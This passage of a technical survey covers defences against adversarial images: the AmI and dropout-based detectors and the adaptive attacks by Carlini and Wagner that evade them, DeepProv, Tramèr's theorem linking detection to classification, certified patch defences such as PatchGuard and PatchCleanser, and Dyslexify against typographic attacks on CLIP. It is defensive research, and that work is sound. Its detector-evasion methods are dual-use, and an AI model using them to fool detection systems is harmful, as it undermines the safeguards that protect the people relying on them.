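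These changes are small. A non-witness two standard deviations above μ loses 2% of its activation, and a witness two standard deviations above the minimum gains 18%. Lowering β strengthens the witnesses more, so at β = 5 the same witness gains 48%.

AmI also distorts the non-witness channels in the pooling layers, which shrink the image between convolutions. It crops each one, for example from 28 by 28 positions to 24 by 24, and stretches it back to its original size. Since the weakening formula removes so little, this distortion may account for much of the effect that Tao and colleagues attribute to weakening.

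They tested AmI on 100 altered photographs for each type of attack. Where the table gives a range, they tried two ways of choosing the wrong identity:

| Attack | AmI | Weakening only | Strengthening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, limit on the largest pixel change | 97–100% | 96–97% | 76–87% |
| Carlini–Wagner, limit on the overall change | 99% | 97–99% | 97–100% |
| FGSM, 1 step | 91% | 86% | 46% |
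| FGSM, repeated in small steps | 90% | 87% | 41% |
| Patch placed on the image | 97–98% | 94–97% | 8–19% |
| Patterned glasses | 85% | 71–76% | 16–19% |
| False alarms on ordinary photographs | 9.9% | 7.9% | 2.3% |

AmI detected 94% of the attacks on average, mostly because of the weakening. The method in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which compares the network's outputs before and after simplifying an image's colours and smoothing it, detected 55% in the same test and raised false alarms on 23.3% of ordinary photographs. But none of the attacks was designed to evade AmI.

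### An attack that keeps trying

Carlini (2019) concluded in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that AmI is not robust. Tao and colleagues had not stated a perturbation bound in their AmI paper, but they told Carlini that they had meant 0.01, about a third of the usual bound.

Carlini's attack at first ignores AmI. It picks a wrong identity at random and computes an image that the original network confidently assigns to that identity. It then checks whether the modified copy gives the same wrong answer and, if not, starts over. The median number of tries was 25, and the attack eventually succeeded on every image. AmI detected none of the final images, while rejecting 9.9% of ordinary ones.

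This result is compatible with the high detection rates that Tao and colleagues reported. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a median of 25 tries would imply a chance of about 2.7%. AmI would then flag about 97% of tries, much as in the original tests. An attacker with a copy of the system can make the failed tries in private and use only the image that works. An attacker who had to submit every try to a live system would probably be flagged many times before succeeding.

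Carlini describes the attack as oblivious to the defence, although it uses AmI's output to decide when to stop. An attacker could instead compute gradients through both versions of the network and steer both versions towards the same wrong identity. Carlini expected this to be much more efficient, but didn't need it.

### The dispute over one setting

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, objected that Carlini had counted only AmI's misses and had used only the default β of 60. They reran the attack with β set to 5, and AmI flagged every adversarial image it had missed before.

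They also had trouble reproducing the original results. At the default setting, AmI detected only 19% and 40% of the patch attacks, compared with the published 97% and 98%. They could match the published rates only by choosing β separately for each attack: 8 for patches, 12 for one-step FGSM, 14 for repeated FGSM, and 16.5 or 19 for glasses. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't choose β this way.

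Two of them later published fuller counts, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025). They used Carlini's code to produce 6,705 altered images and compared the answers of the two versions of the network. At β = 5, the results were:

| Original network | Modified copy | Does AmI flag the image? | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same answer | No | 437 |
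| Right | Different answer | Yes | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Right answer | Yes | 0 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | No | 0 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | Yes | 1,320 |

AmI flagged all 1,320 images that had fooled the original network, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 that had not, a false-alarm rate of about 92%. The copy recognised the right person in only 437 of the 6,705 images, or 6.5%. It disagreed with the original network on almost every image, so a copy that named people at random would have detected the attacks about as well.

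The attack had altered all 5,385 images without fooling the network. The false-alarm rate for unaltered photographs could be lower, but Ma and Ye do not report it. They also do not explain why the attack fooled the original network on 1,320 of 6,705 images in this run but on only 13 of 4,264 in the run with β at 60. Changing β has no effect on the original network, so it cannot account for the difference.

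They also did not adapt the attack to the new setting. The images that AmI missed had happened to pass at β = 60, so catching them at β = 5 shows little about images selected to pass at β = 5. Since none of the 1,320 images passed, finding one by random retries would probably take far longer, but an attack computed on both versions of the network wouldn't need to depend on chance.

AmI's results depended on the software and operating system. The original network classified an altered picture of person 1997 as person 32. The copy classified it as person 32 on Linux with the Caffe library, 722 on a Mac with PyTorch and 845 on Windows with PyTorch. AmI therefore missed the attack on Linux, where the two networks agreed, and detected it on the Mac and Windows.

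### Disagreement under dropout

An earlier detector compares many randomly thinned versions of the same network. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, left dropout on while the network classified, ran each image through it 50 times and measured how much the outputs varied. If F₁ to F_T are the lists of class probabilities from T runs, the score is

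U = average of ‖F_t‖² − ‖average of F_t‖²,

where ‖F‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a list. If every run gives two classes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, U is 0. If half of the runs give 0.1 and 0.9 instead, U is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. Feinman and colleagues expected adversarial inputs to lie where the network is unsure, so that their scores would be high. They combined U with a measure of how close the image's activations in the last hidden layer are to those of training images from the predicted class.

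Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors and found that the hardest to evade was the one that measures disagreement between a network's predictions under dropout. On CIFAR-10, it detected 95% of the images made with the Carlini–Wagner attack when the attack was not designed to evade the detector. Their first adaptive attack treated "adversarial" as an extra class to avoid, but the detector still caught 60% of the images.

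Carlini and Wagner then fixed several random dropout patterns to get several ordinary networks, and searched for one alteration that fooled them all. An image altered this way will probably fool the network under most other patterns too, so the runs give the same wrong answer and U stays low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the alterations were about five times larger than for the undefended network, but still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

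The extra difficulty probably comes from having to fool networks that the attacker hasn't seen, as in a transfer attack. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) also does not call dropout a convincing defence on its own, and suggests that dropout greatly underestimates how unsure the network should be.

### DeepProv: a detector combined with repairs

In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) try to correct the network's answer as well as detect the attack. They record the activations that ordinary and adversarial inputs produce, and train a second network to tell the two sets apart. They then look at which neurons this second network relies on.

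DeepProv zeroes neurons that are active only under attack and moves other suspicious activations to a value typical of ordinary inputs. Ben Hmida and colleagues keep one of these repairs only if it raises accuracy under attack by more than it lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The repairs don't change the network's weights.

The repairs worked less well on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, so they added a detector and applied the repairs only to inputs that it judged adversarial. They made a separate set of repairs for each of six attacks. The last column shows how the set made for PGD did against all six:

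| Attack | No repairs | Repairs made for this attack | Repairs made for PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | – | 84.7% |
| FGSM | 11.1% | 64.7% | 39.0% |
| PGD | 3.1% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| PGD with automatic step size and a different loss | 4.1% | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| SPSA, which estimates gradients from outputs | 24.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Square Attack | 4.1% | 37.6% | 25.3% |
| SIT, a transfer attack | 0.8% | 17.7% | 9.1% |

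The last column is closer to what a defender would face, because the attacker chooses the attack after the defender has chosen the repairs. None of the six sets kept accuracy above about 12% under all six attacks, and guessing among ten classes would give 10%. The perturbation bound was as high as 0.3, almost ten times the usual bound for CIFAR-10, so these figures can't be compared with those on RobustBench.

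The results also don't include an attack adapted to the repaired network. An attacker who evades the detector only has to fool the original network, whose accuracy under PGD was 3.1%. Such evasion has worked against other detectors, including one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner attacked, a second network that took its input from the inner layers of the first. It detected 99% of simple attacks, but an adaptive attack defeated it completely with alterations that were only 34% larger and still invisible.

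### What an alarm is worth

After an alarm, a system can ask for another photograph, alert a person or switch to a more robust version of the network. If it only rejects the input, the benefit depends on what the attacker wants. Rejection stops someone trying to unlock another person's phone, but it may suit someone trying to avoid recognition by a surveillance camera, unless a person follows up the alarm.

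Robust accuracy has to be redefined for a system that may decline to answer. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts an image as a success only if two conditions hold:

- The system classifies the unaltered image correctly. Declining to answer counts as an error here, so a system that rejects everything scores zero.
- For every alteration within the bound, the system either gives the correct answer or declines.

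Most papers on detectors report separate error rates instead. Tramèr converts these with a cautious estimate:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false alarms − missed attacks − errors on unaltered images.

The true score may be higher than this estimate, because one image can count towards more than one kind of error. For AmI against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which it detected 97% of the time, the estimated score is 100 − 9.9 − 3, or about 87%, minus the original network's own error rate. Under Carlini's attack, AmI misses every altered input, so the score is zero.

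False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is adversarial and that a detector catches 94% of them. Among a million inputs, it correctly flags 940. The number of false alarms depends on the detector's false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 99,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.6% |
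| 0.1% | 999 | 48% |

At AmI's published rates, the system would turn away about 105 ordinary users for every attack it stopped. This could be worthwhile for a bank vault but not for a phone. At the 92% false-alarm rate in the 2025 results, it would turn away more than 900,000 people. The last two rows are optimistic because, in practice, lowering the false-alarm rate makes the system miss more attacks.

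Many papers report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random adversarial input gets a higher alarm score than a random ordinary one. Feinman and colleagues reported 85–93%. The area doesn't measure how many attacks a detector catches at a tolerable false-alarm rate, so Carlini and Wagner recommend that papers at least report the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

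Tramèr proves that anyone with a detector that is robust up to a bound ε can build a classifier that is equally robust up to ε/2. Detecting that an image has been altered is therefore closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it might seem.

The classifier uses the detector as follows:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives an answer, output that answer.
2. If it declines, search all images within ε/2 of this one for an image that the detector does not reject. Output the detector's answer for that image.
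3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, take an image x on which the detector is robust up to ε, and suppose an attacker changes it by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the detector classifies x̂, the label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search will find an input that it classifies, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector classifies x correctly.

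The search may find a different image, x′, first. But x′ is at most ε/2 from x̂, which is at most ε/2 from x, so x′ is at most ε from x. The detector is robust over that distance and did not reject x′, so its answer for x′ is also correct, and the classifier is therefore right in every case.

An error-correcting code that represents each bit as 000 or 111 lets the receiver detect up to two errors but correct only one. To correct an error, the receiver looks for the nearest valid message. Similarly, the classifier looks for a nearby image that the detector accepts.

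The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector for ε that rejects an image whenever the classifier gives a different answer somewhere within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε and the classifier now gives a wrong answer. The image halfway between the original and the altered one is within ε/2 of both. The classifier gives the correct answer there, which differs from its answer on the altered image, so the detector rejects the altered image. However, this detector is less accurate on ordinary images, because its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

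Both constructions are too slow to use because they search a region with thousands of dimensions. They need no extra training data, though, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data is the main obstacle to robust classification. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. If slow computation alone doesn't make classifiers much more robust, then a detector that is very robust to changes within some bound would be as surprising as a classifier that is very robust within half that bound.

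### Checking claims of easy detection

Tramèr used this result to check 14 published detectors against the best classifiers of 2021. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. These are four of the results for CIFAR-10:

| Detector's bound | Robust accuracy with detection, as reported | Best classifier at half the bound |
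|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| 26/255 | 80% | 44% |

Most of the detectors were tested only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade them. An input that fails the check may have been altered, but passing is only weak evidence that it wasn't. The Odds are Odd, which proposed the detector in the second row, made a plausible claim, but Tramèr and colleagues broke that detector in 2020.

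The check is still useful with updated figures. RobustBench's leading network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, so a claim that a CIFAR-10 detector exceeds this figure at 16/255 implies a new record for robust classification at 8/255. *USAD* (2026), which combines several statistical tests on a network's features, reports perfect detection of five standard attacks on a ResNet-18, including AutoAttack. This result probably applies only to those five attacks. If it held for single images and for every possible attack within the bound, with few false alarms, it would solve most of the problem of robust classification at half the bound.

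Results with mathematical guarantees, which weak attacks can't inflate, fit the theorem well. In 2021, the best such classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255. When both bounds were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. Allowing a system to decline inputs thus roughly doubled the perturbation it could withstand, but the problem remained hard. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) builds on the theorem to show that a defender who can both decline inputs and learn from the test inputs needs fewer training examples.

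Tramèr's scepticism depends on the assumption that extra computation on each input helps little. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that it can help in some cases. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task in which a defender who computes more after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed network trained with the same resources. But they designed the task for the proof, and it requires generating one of many valid answers rather than classifying images.

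The theorem also requires a measure of distance in which two changes of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. This holds for the usual limits on pixel changes but not for the size of a patch, an area of the image that the attacker may change completely. Two small patches in opposite corners produce an image that no single patch of twice the size could produce, so the proof doesn't rule out that detecting patches is much easier than classifying patched images correctly.

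## Masking the features a patch can reach, with a proof

An adversarial patch is a small area of an image that the attacker may change without limit, while the rest of the image stays the same. Most of the attacks described so far instead change every pixel slightly. A patch is usually visible, but an attacker can print it and stick it on an object without access to the camera or computer. Eykholt and colleagues showed in 2018 that small stickers can make a network misread a stop sign, and patches also work against models that control robots.

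The first defences tried to find and clean the suspicious area before classification. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, broke most of them with simple white-box attacks and proposed the first defence with a proof, but training it took too much computation for large networks and images. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, obtained a proof with less computation by suppressing features inside the network.

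### Why a small patch controls a whole network

The last convolutional layer of an image classifier outputs a list of features for each position in a grid. Applying the final layer to each position's features gives that position's evidence for each class, and averaging this evidence over all positions gives the network's usual class scores.

Xiang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the image, and it misclassified 99.9% of ImageNet photographs. They attributed this to two features of its design. The first is the size of its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect a given position. This measures 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the whole 224 by 224 image, so a patch anywhere can affect practically every position. The second is that the network averages across positions, which lets a few enormous values outweigh all the others. The patches made nearly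 every final answer wrong while raising the share of positions favouring a wrong class only from 59.9% to 84.4%.

### Small receptive fields and a masking rule

PatchGuard addresses the first weakness by using a network with small receptive fields. The main version uses BagNet-17, a variant of ResNet-50 in which smaller filters limit each position to an area of 17 by 17 pixels. If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field is r pixels wide and neighbouring receptive fields are s pixels apart, the patch can reach at most

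w = (p + r − 1) / s, rounded up,

positions in each direction. A patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture is about 32 pixels wide, and s is 8 in BagNet-17, so w is 48/8 = 6. The patch reaches at most 36 of the 676 positions, or about 5%.

A masking rule then replaces the averaging. For each class separately, PatchGuard does the following:

1. Set any negative evidence to zero.
2. Find the window of w by w positions with the most evidence for the class.
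3. Remove that window and add up the evidence that is left.

The class with the highest total wins. The rule applies to every image, attacked or not.

Suppose there are only six positions, in a row, and a patch can reach two neighbouring ones. The true class has evidence of 1 at each position and a wrong class has 0. The attacker sets the true class to 0 at the two positions within reach and puts 50 at each of them for the wrong class:

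| Class | Evidence at the six positions | Plain total | Total after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, no attack | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong, no attack | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True, attacked | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong, attacked | 0, 0, 50, 50, 0, 0 | 100 | 0 |

The wrong class wins 100 to 4 without masking, but with masking the true class wins 2 to 0 wherever the patch is. The first step also matters. If negative evidence counted, the attacker could put −50 at both positions for the true class, and masking would not remove these values because it removes only high ones.

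### How the certificate works

A class's total after masking is the smallest total that removing any one window can leave. The positions the patch can reach form one of these windows, so a wrong class's total can't exceed the evidence outside that window, which the attacker can't change. If the attacker makes the evidence inside the window large enough, the rule removes that window.

For the true class, the attacker can do no worse than set all the evidence within reach to zero. The masking rule then removes the strongest window from what is left, so the true class can lose two windows in all. The correct answer is safe if, for every window w that a patch could reach and every wrong class,

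wrong class's evidence outside w < true class's evidence outside w − true class's strongest remaining window.

In the example this is 0 < 4 − 2 for each of the five possible patch positions. If the wrong class had natural evidence of 0.6 at every position, the left side would be 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 and the condition would fail. The network would still classify the unaltered image correctly, by 4 to 2.4, but an attacker with full control of the evidence at two positions could make the wrong class win by 2.4 to 2. An image that fails the check may still be safe, because a real attacker can change the evidence only through the pixels and might find no patch that produces the necessary values.

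For BagNet-17 and a 2% patch, the check covers 441 windows and 999 wrong classes. It runs the network only once, on the unaltered image, and then just adds and compares numbers, so it doesn't require running an attack. The limits hold whatever the patch contains, even if an attacker designed it with knowledge of the defence.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defended network classifies correctly and that pass such a check. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks such as AutoAttack give only an upper bound. Gradient masking can't inflate it, since the proof doesn't use gradients.

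The guarantee holds only if the attacker uses a single patch, no larger than the defender planned for, and changes nothing outside it. The main tests use square patches, which can be anywhere in the image, even on top of the object. Overestimating the patch size lowers accuracy only slightly. On ImageNette, using a mask meant for a 4.5% patch against a 1% patch reduced certified accuracy from 89.0% to 86.0% and clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

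### What PatchGuard achieves and what it costs

These are the results for PatchGuard with BagNet-17:

| Images | Patch size, share of image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 55.1% | 32.3% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 54.1% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 84.5% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 83.9% | 47.3% |

On CIFAR-10, a version whose features each see a narrow strip of the image did better, with 57.7% certified accuracy against the larger patch.

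An undefended ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and an undefended BagNet-17 only 56.5%. Small receptive fields thus lower clean accuracy by almost 20 points, and masking lowers it by about two more. A feature computed from 17 by 17 pixels can indicate fur or part of an eye, but not how the parts of an animal fit together.

Larger receptive fields restore some accuracy but let the patch reach more positions. With fields 33 pixels wide, a 2% patch can reach about 11% of the positions instead of 5%. According to Xiang's *patch defense leaderboard*, this version has 60.4% clean accuracy and 24.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet.

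Masking does little harm because most images contain more evidence than the network needs. On ImageNette, a BagNet-17 without masking had 95.5% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy against a 2% patch, compared with 95.0% and 86.7% with masking. Training the network with masked features raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 13.3% to 26.0% and left clean accuracy about the same. Unlike the gains from the channel modules, this gain can't be an artifact of testing against a weak attack.

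### PatchCleanser: masking pixels instead

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), from the same group, masks the image instead of the features, which removes the need for small receptive fields. It treats the classifier as a black box, so it works with any network and suppresses nothing inside it. It uses 36 square masks, spaced so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, each mask is 64 pixels wide.

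1. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the answers agree, output that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each copy whose answer differs from the most common one, and add every possible second mask to it. If the answer never changes, output it.
3. If no copy passes this test, output the most common answer from the first step.

Suppose an attacker puts a patch on a picture of a dog to make the network answer "cat". Most of the 36 copies still show the patch and give "cat", but the copy whose mask hides the patch gives "dog". Adding a second mask to that copy doesn't change the answer, because the patch is already hidden, so the defence outputs "dog". If another copy gives "fox" while the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will hide the patch and change the answer to "dog", so the defence discards "fox".

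This reasoning holds only if the network recognises the dog through any two masks. To certify an image, the defender runs the network on the unaltered picture under all 666 combinations of one or two masks. If every answer is correct, no single patch of the size the defender planned for can change the output, because any masked copy that hides the patch is identical to a masked copy of the original that the defender has already checked.

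| Defence | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified (2% patch) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified (2.4% patch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 83.9% | 47.3% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 53.0% | 97.8% | 78.8% |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% | 98.7% | 89.1% |

With the vision transformer, PatchCleanser certifies more ImageNet images than PatchGuard classifies correctly without an attack, and it loses less than one percentage point of clean accuracy. Some of the improvement comes from newer networks, but PatchCleanser with a ResNet-50 still certifies about twice as many ImageNet images as PatchGuard.

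The main drawback is speed. PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 44 for PatchGuard. With fewer, larger masks, PatchCleanser took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of the pictures.

The method can also handle other patch shapes or multiple patches if the masks change to match. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% of the image and 49.8% when the attacker could choose any rectangle of that area. It was 63.2% for one 2% patch and 45.8% for two 1% patches.

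Xiang and colleagues also tested Minority Reports, a detector that uses a single round of masks and raises an alarm when the answers differ. For up to 74.3% of ImageNet pictures, it certified that an attacker could cause an alarm but not a wrong answer. At that setting its clean accuracy was also only 74.3%. When they adjusted it to a clean accuracy of about 84%, it certified about 60% of pictures, about the same as PatchCleanser, which always gives an answer. The theorem relating detection to classification doesn't apply to patches, but detection was not much easier here either.

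### Better training and newer certificates

A certificate fails if any pair of masks leads to a wrong answer, so training should focus on the worst pairs. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) find the mask that raises the loss most, add the second mask that raises it most, and train on the masked image. This raised PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 58.1% to 62.3% for a 3% patch. For a 2% patch, a version of their method tops Xiang's leaderboard for defences that always give a prediction, with 64.9% certified and 82.4% clean accuracy. The leaderboard may be out of date, since the group has not added new papers to its *adv patch paper list* since about January 2024.

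Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report much higher figures in *CertMask*, with 75.5% on ImageNet for a 2% patch and 96.4% on CIFAR-10 for a 2.4% patch. CertMask uses one round of masks, arranged so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the predictions on the masked images differ and one class appears exactly six times, it outputs that class. Otherwise it outputs the most common class.

The six copies without the patch should give the right answer, but the patch is still at least partly visible in the others. A copy with only a small part of the patch visible may well give the right answer too. The right class then appears more than six times, and the rule falls back on the most common class, which the attacker may control. The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that the vote picks the right class. The 75.5% is therefore not a certificate in the same sense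 as PatchCleanser's 62.1%. It is close to the 74.3% that Minority Reports achieved for detection, also with a single round of masks.

The 64.9% from 2023 still seems to be the highest figure for this test among defences with a complete proof. PatchGuard's masking rule also still performs fairly well. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) tested it again alongside a newer method. PatchGuard certified more images than the newer method when only the network's first choice counted, but its clean accuracy was lower.

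Work in 2026 has dealt more with practical problems, such as the fact that images may already contain a patch when a system receives them. PatchCleanser's certificate applies to an unaltered test image. If a patch has fooled the network, the mask that hides it changes the answer, so a check that requires all answers to agree must fail. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses up to four masks at once, which allows for both a patch that is already there and another that an attacker might add. In a test on ImageNet pictures altered with patches 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the image, it gave the right answer with a certificate for 35.1% of the altered pictures that fooled the undefended network.

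The extra masks make ordinary certificates harder to obtain. With a 32-pixel patch, MRCert certified 39.5% of clean images, compared with 53.4% for *PatchCURE* (2023), a framework for trading certified accuracy against clean accuracy and speed. But PatchCURE could not certify any of the altered images that fooled the network.

Traffic signs show how much these figures depend on the images. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 pictures of German signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of the pictures. A sign's meaning depends on the digits or symbol in the middle, which a single mask can hide. With a smaller network, none of the 651 speed-limit signs passed the check.

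Saxena and colleagues then trained the ResNet-50 on images covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra emphasis on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, and clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. They also attacked the networks with actual patches. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser lowered accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 74.6%, because the network misclassified the masked signs. With the new training, it raised accuracy from 80.7% to 85.7%. They had designed these patches against the undefended network, so a better attack could lower the 85.7%, but not below the certified 60.0% on the same images.

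### Why the proof does not cover changes to the whole image

PatchGuard and PatchCleanser both depend on some evidence that the attacker cannot change. An attacker who can slightly change every pixel can affect every receptive field, however small, so the evidence outside a window no longer limits what the attacker can achieve. In the example with six positions, suppose that such an attack lowers the true class's evidence from 1 to 0.4 everywhere and raises the wrong class's from 0 to 0.6. Masking removes two positions from each class, and the wrong class still wins by 2.4 to 1.6.

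PatchCleanser's proof fails for the same reason. It requires a masked copy of the attacked image to be identical to a masked copy of the original, but if the attack changes the whole image, the pixels outside any mask also differ. An ordinarily trained classifier with 89.1% certified accuracy against patches on CIFAR-10 could still have a robust accuracy near zero against whole-image perturbations of size 8/255.

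A proof for changes spread over the whole image has to bound how far those changes can move the network's outputs, rather than how many features they can reach. This is harder because small changes can add up across thousands of pixels, as they do in FGSM.

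## Suppressing attention heads and features located by interpretability research

A word on a sticky note, with no computed pattern, may be enough to fool a network that can read text in images. Two recent defences against such local attacks draw on interpretability research, which tries to work out what the individual parts of a trained network do. Researchers look for the parts through which the attack affects the output and suppress only those, without retraining the network. Neither defence comes with a proof of robustness.

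### Words that override the picture

CLIP is an image-text model made of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the text describes the image. To classify an image, a user compares its list with the lists for "a photo of a firearm", "a photo of a banana" and so on, and takes the closest match.

CLIP also learns to recognise words in images, so an attacker can try to fool it by writing the name of a wrong class on the picture or the object. This is called a typographic attack. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Dyslexify* by printing a wrong class name at a random place on each ImageNet-100 image. The accuracy of five CLIP models fell from between 74% and 85% to between 47% and 62%.

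### Finding the heads that read

CLIP's image network is a transformer. It cuts the image into square patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each one. An additional class token belongs to no patch and supplies the network's final output. In each layer, several attention heads pass information between tokens. For every token, a head computes weights that add up to 1 over all the tokens, and adds a correspondingly weighted mix of their information. The class token c therefore becomes

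c + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ,

where hᵢ is the contribution of head i.

Hufe and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the class token at every layer of CLIP to find where it processes text in images. Some classifiers predicted the object in the picture, and others predicted the word added to it. Accuracy on the object rose gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy on the word stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the end. The attention heads caused this sharp rise, while the feedforward half of each layer tended to remove information.

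They then gave each head a score for how much of its attention goes to text:

score = attention from the class token to patches with text / attention from the class token to all patches.

The researchers scored each attention head by how much of the class token's attention to image patches went to patches with text, adding this up over 10,000 photographs with text printed along the bottom. For example, if the class token gives 40% of its attention to itself, 45% to patches with text and 15% to other patches, the score for that image is 0.45/0.60, or 75%. In the smallest model, only a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network.

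A high score doesn't prove that a head causes the errors, so Hufe and colleagues also changed the attention of the selected heads. Moving attention from the patches to the class token weakened the attacks, and moving it the other way strengthened them. In one example, a firearm had the word "banana" on it, and the original model gave "banana" a probability of 96.8% and "firearm" 3.2%. Moving attention to the class token raised "firearm" to 75.4%.

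Dyslexify chooses which heads to remove as follows:

1. Rank all heads by their score.
2. Take the next head on the list and measure accuracy without it, both on ordinary images and on images with added text. Heads already chosen stay switched off.
3. If accuracy on the images with text does not rise, keep the head and go to the next one. Stop after ten such heads in a row.
4. Otherwise remove the head, unless this would put accuracy on ordinary images a full percentage point below the original model's. In that case, stop.

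Removing a head means zeroing its contribution hᵢ to the class token for every image. The head still passes information between the other tokens. The procedure needs no gradients, and the finished model takes no longer to run than the original. But it considers each head only once, so it can miss a pair of heads whose removal helps only when both are removed.

### What Dyslexify gains and costs

The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, with the models in order of size. The last column gives accuracy with a simpler defence that Hufe and colleagues also tried, in which a program finds and blurs any text in the image before the original CLIP processes the image.

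| Model | Heads removed | Ordinary images, before and after | Images with added text, before and after | Added text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4%, 75.0% | 46.9%, 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8%, 79.5% | 51.9%, 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7%, 83.4% | 54.1%, 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2%, 82.6% | 46.7%, 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1%, 84.7% | 61.9%, 78.6% | 80.8% |

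Dyslexify removes at most 10.1% of the heads. It raises accuracy on images with added text by up to 22.06 points, recovering 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the added text, and lowers accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images by less than one point. On photographs of objects with handwritten sticky notes, accuracy rises by 9 to 31 points. ViT-L loses slightly more accuracy on two other sets of ordinary images, 1.2 points on dishes of food and 1.7 points on types of aircraft.

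Blurring the text did better for every model, by 11 points for ViT-G, and changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.3 points. However, the text finder has to run on every image. Hufe and colleagues also value Dyslexify because it shows how the attack works, which blurring doesn't do. On these figures, blurring is the better choice if accuracy is all that matters, although an attacker could look for lettering that the text finder misses.

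Dyslexify's biggest drawback is that the model can no longer read well. The five models lost between 9 and 31 points on a test of recognising single words in photographs. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend it only where manipulation by text is a greater danger than being unable to read well.

They also compared it with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that trains one additional token and places it in CLIP's text prompts. The results for ViT-L are mixed:

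| Images | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100, 1,000 attacks with sticky notes | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| Disentangling, 180 attacks with sticky notes | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| PAINT, 110 attacks with sticky notes | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
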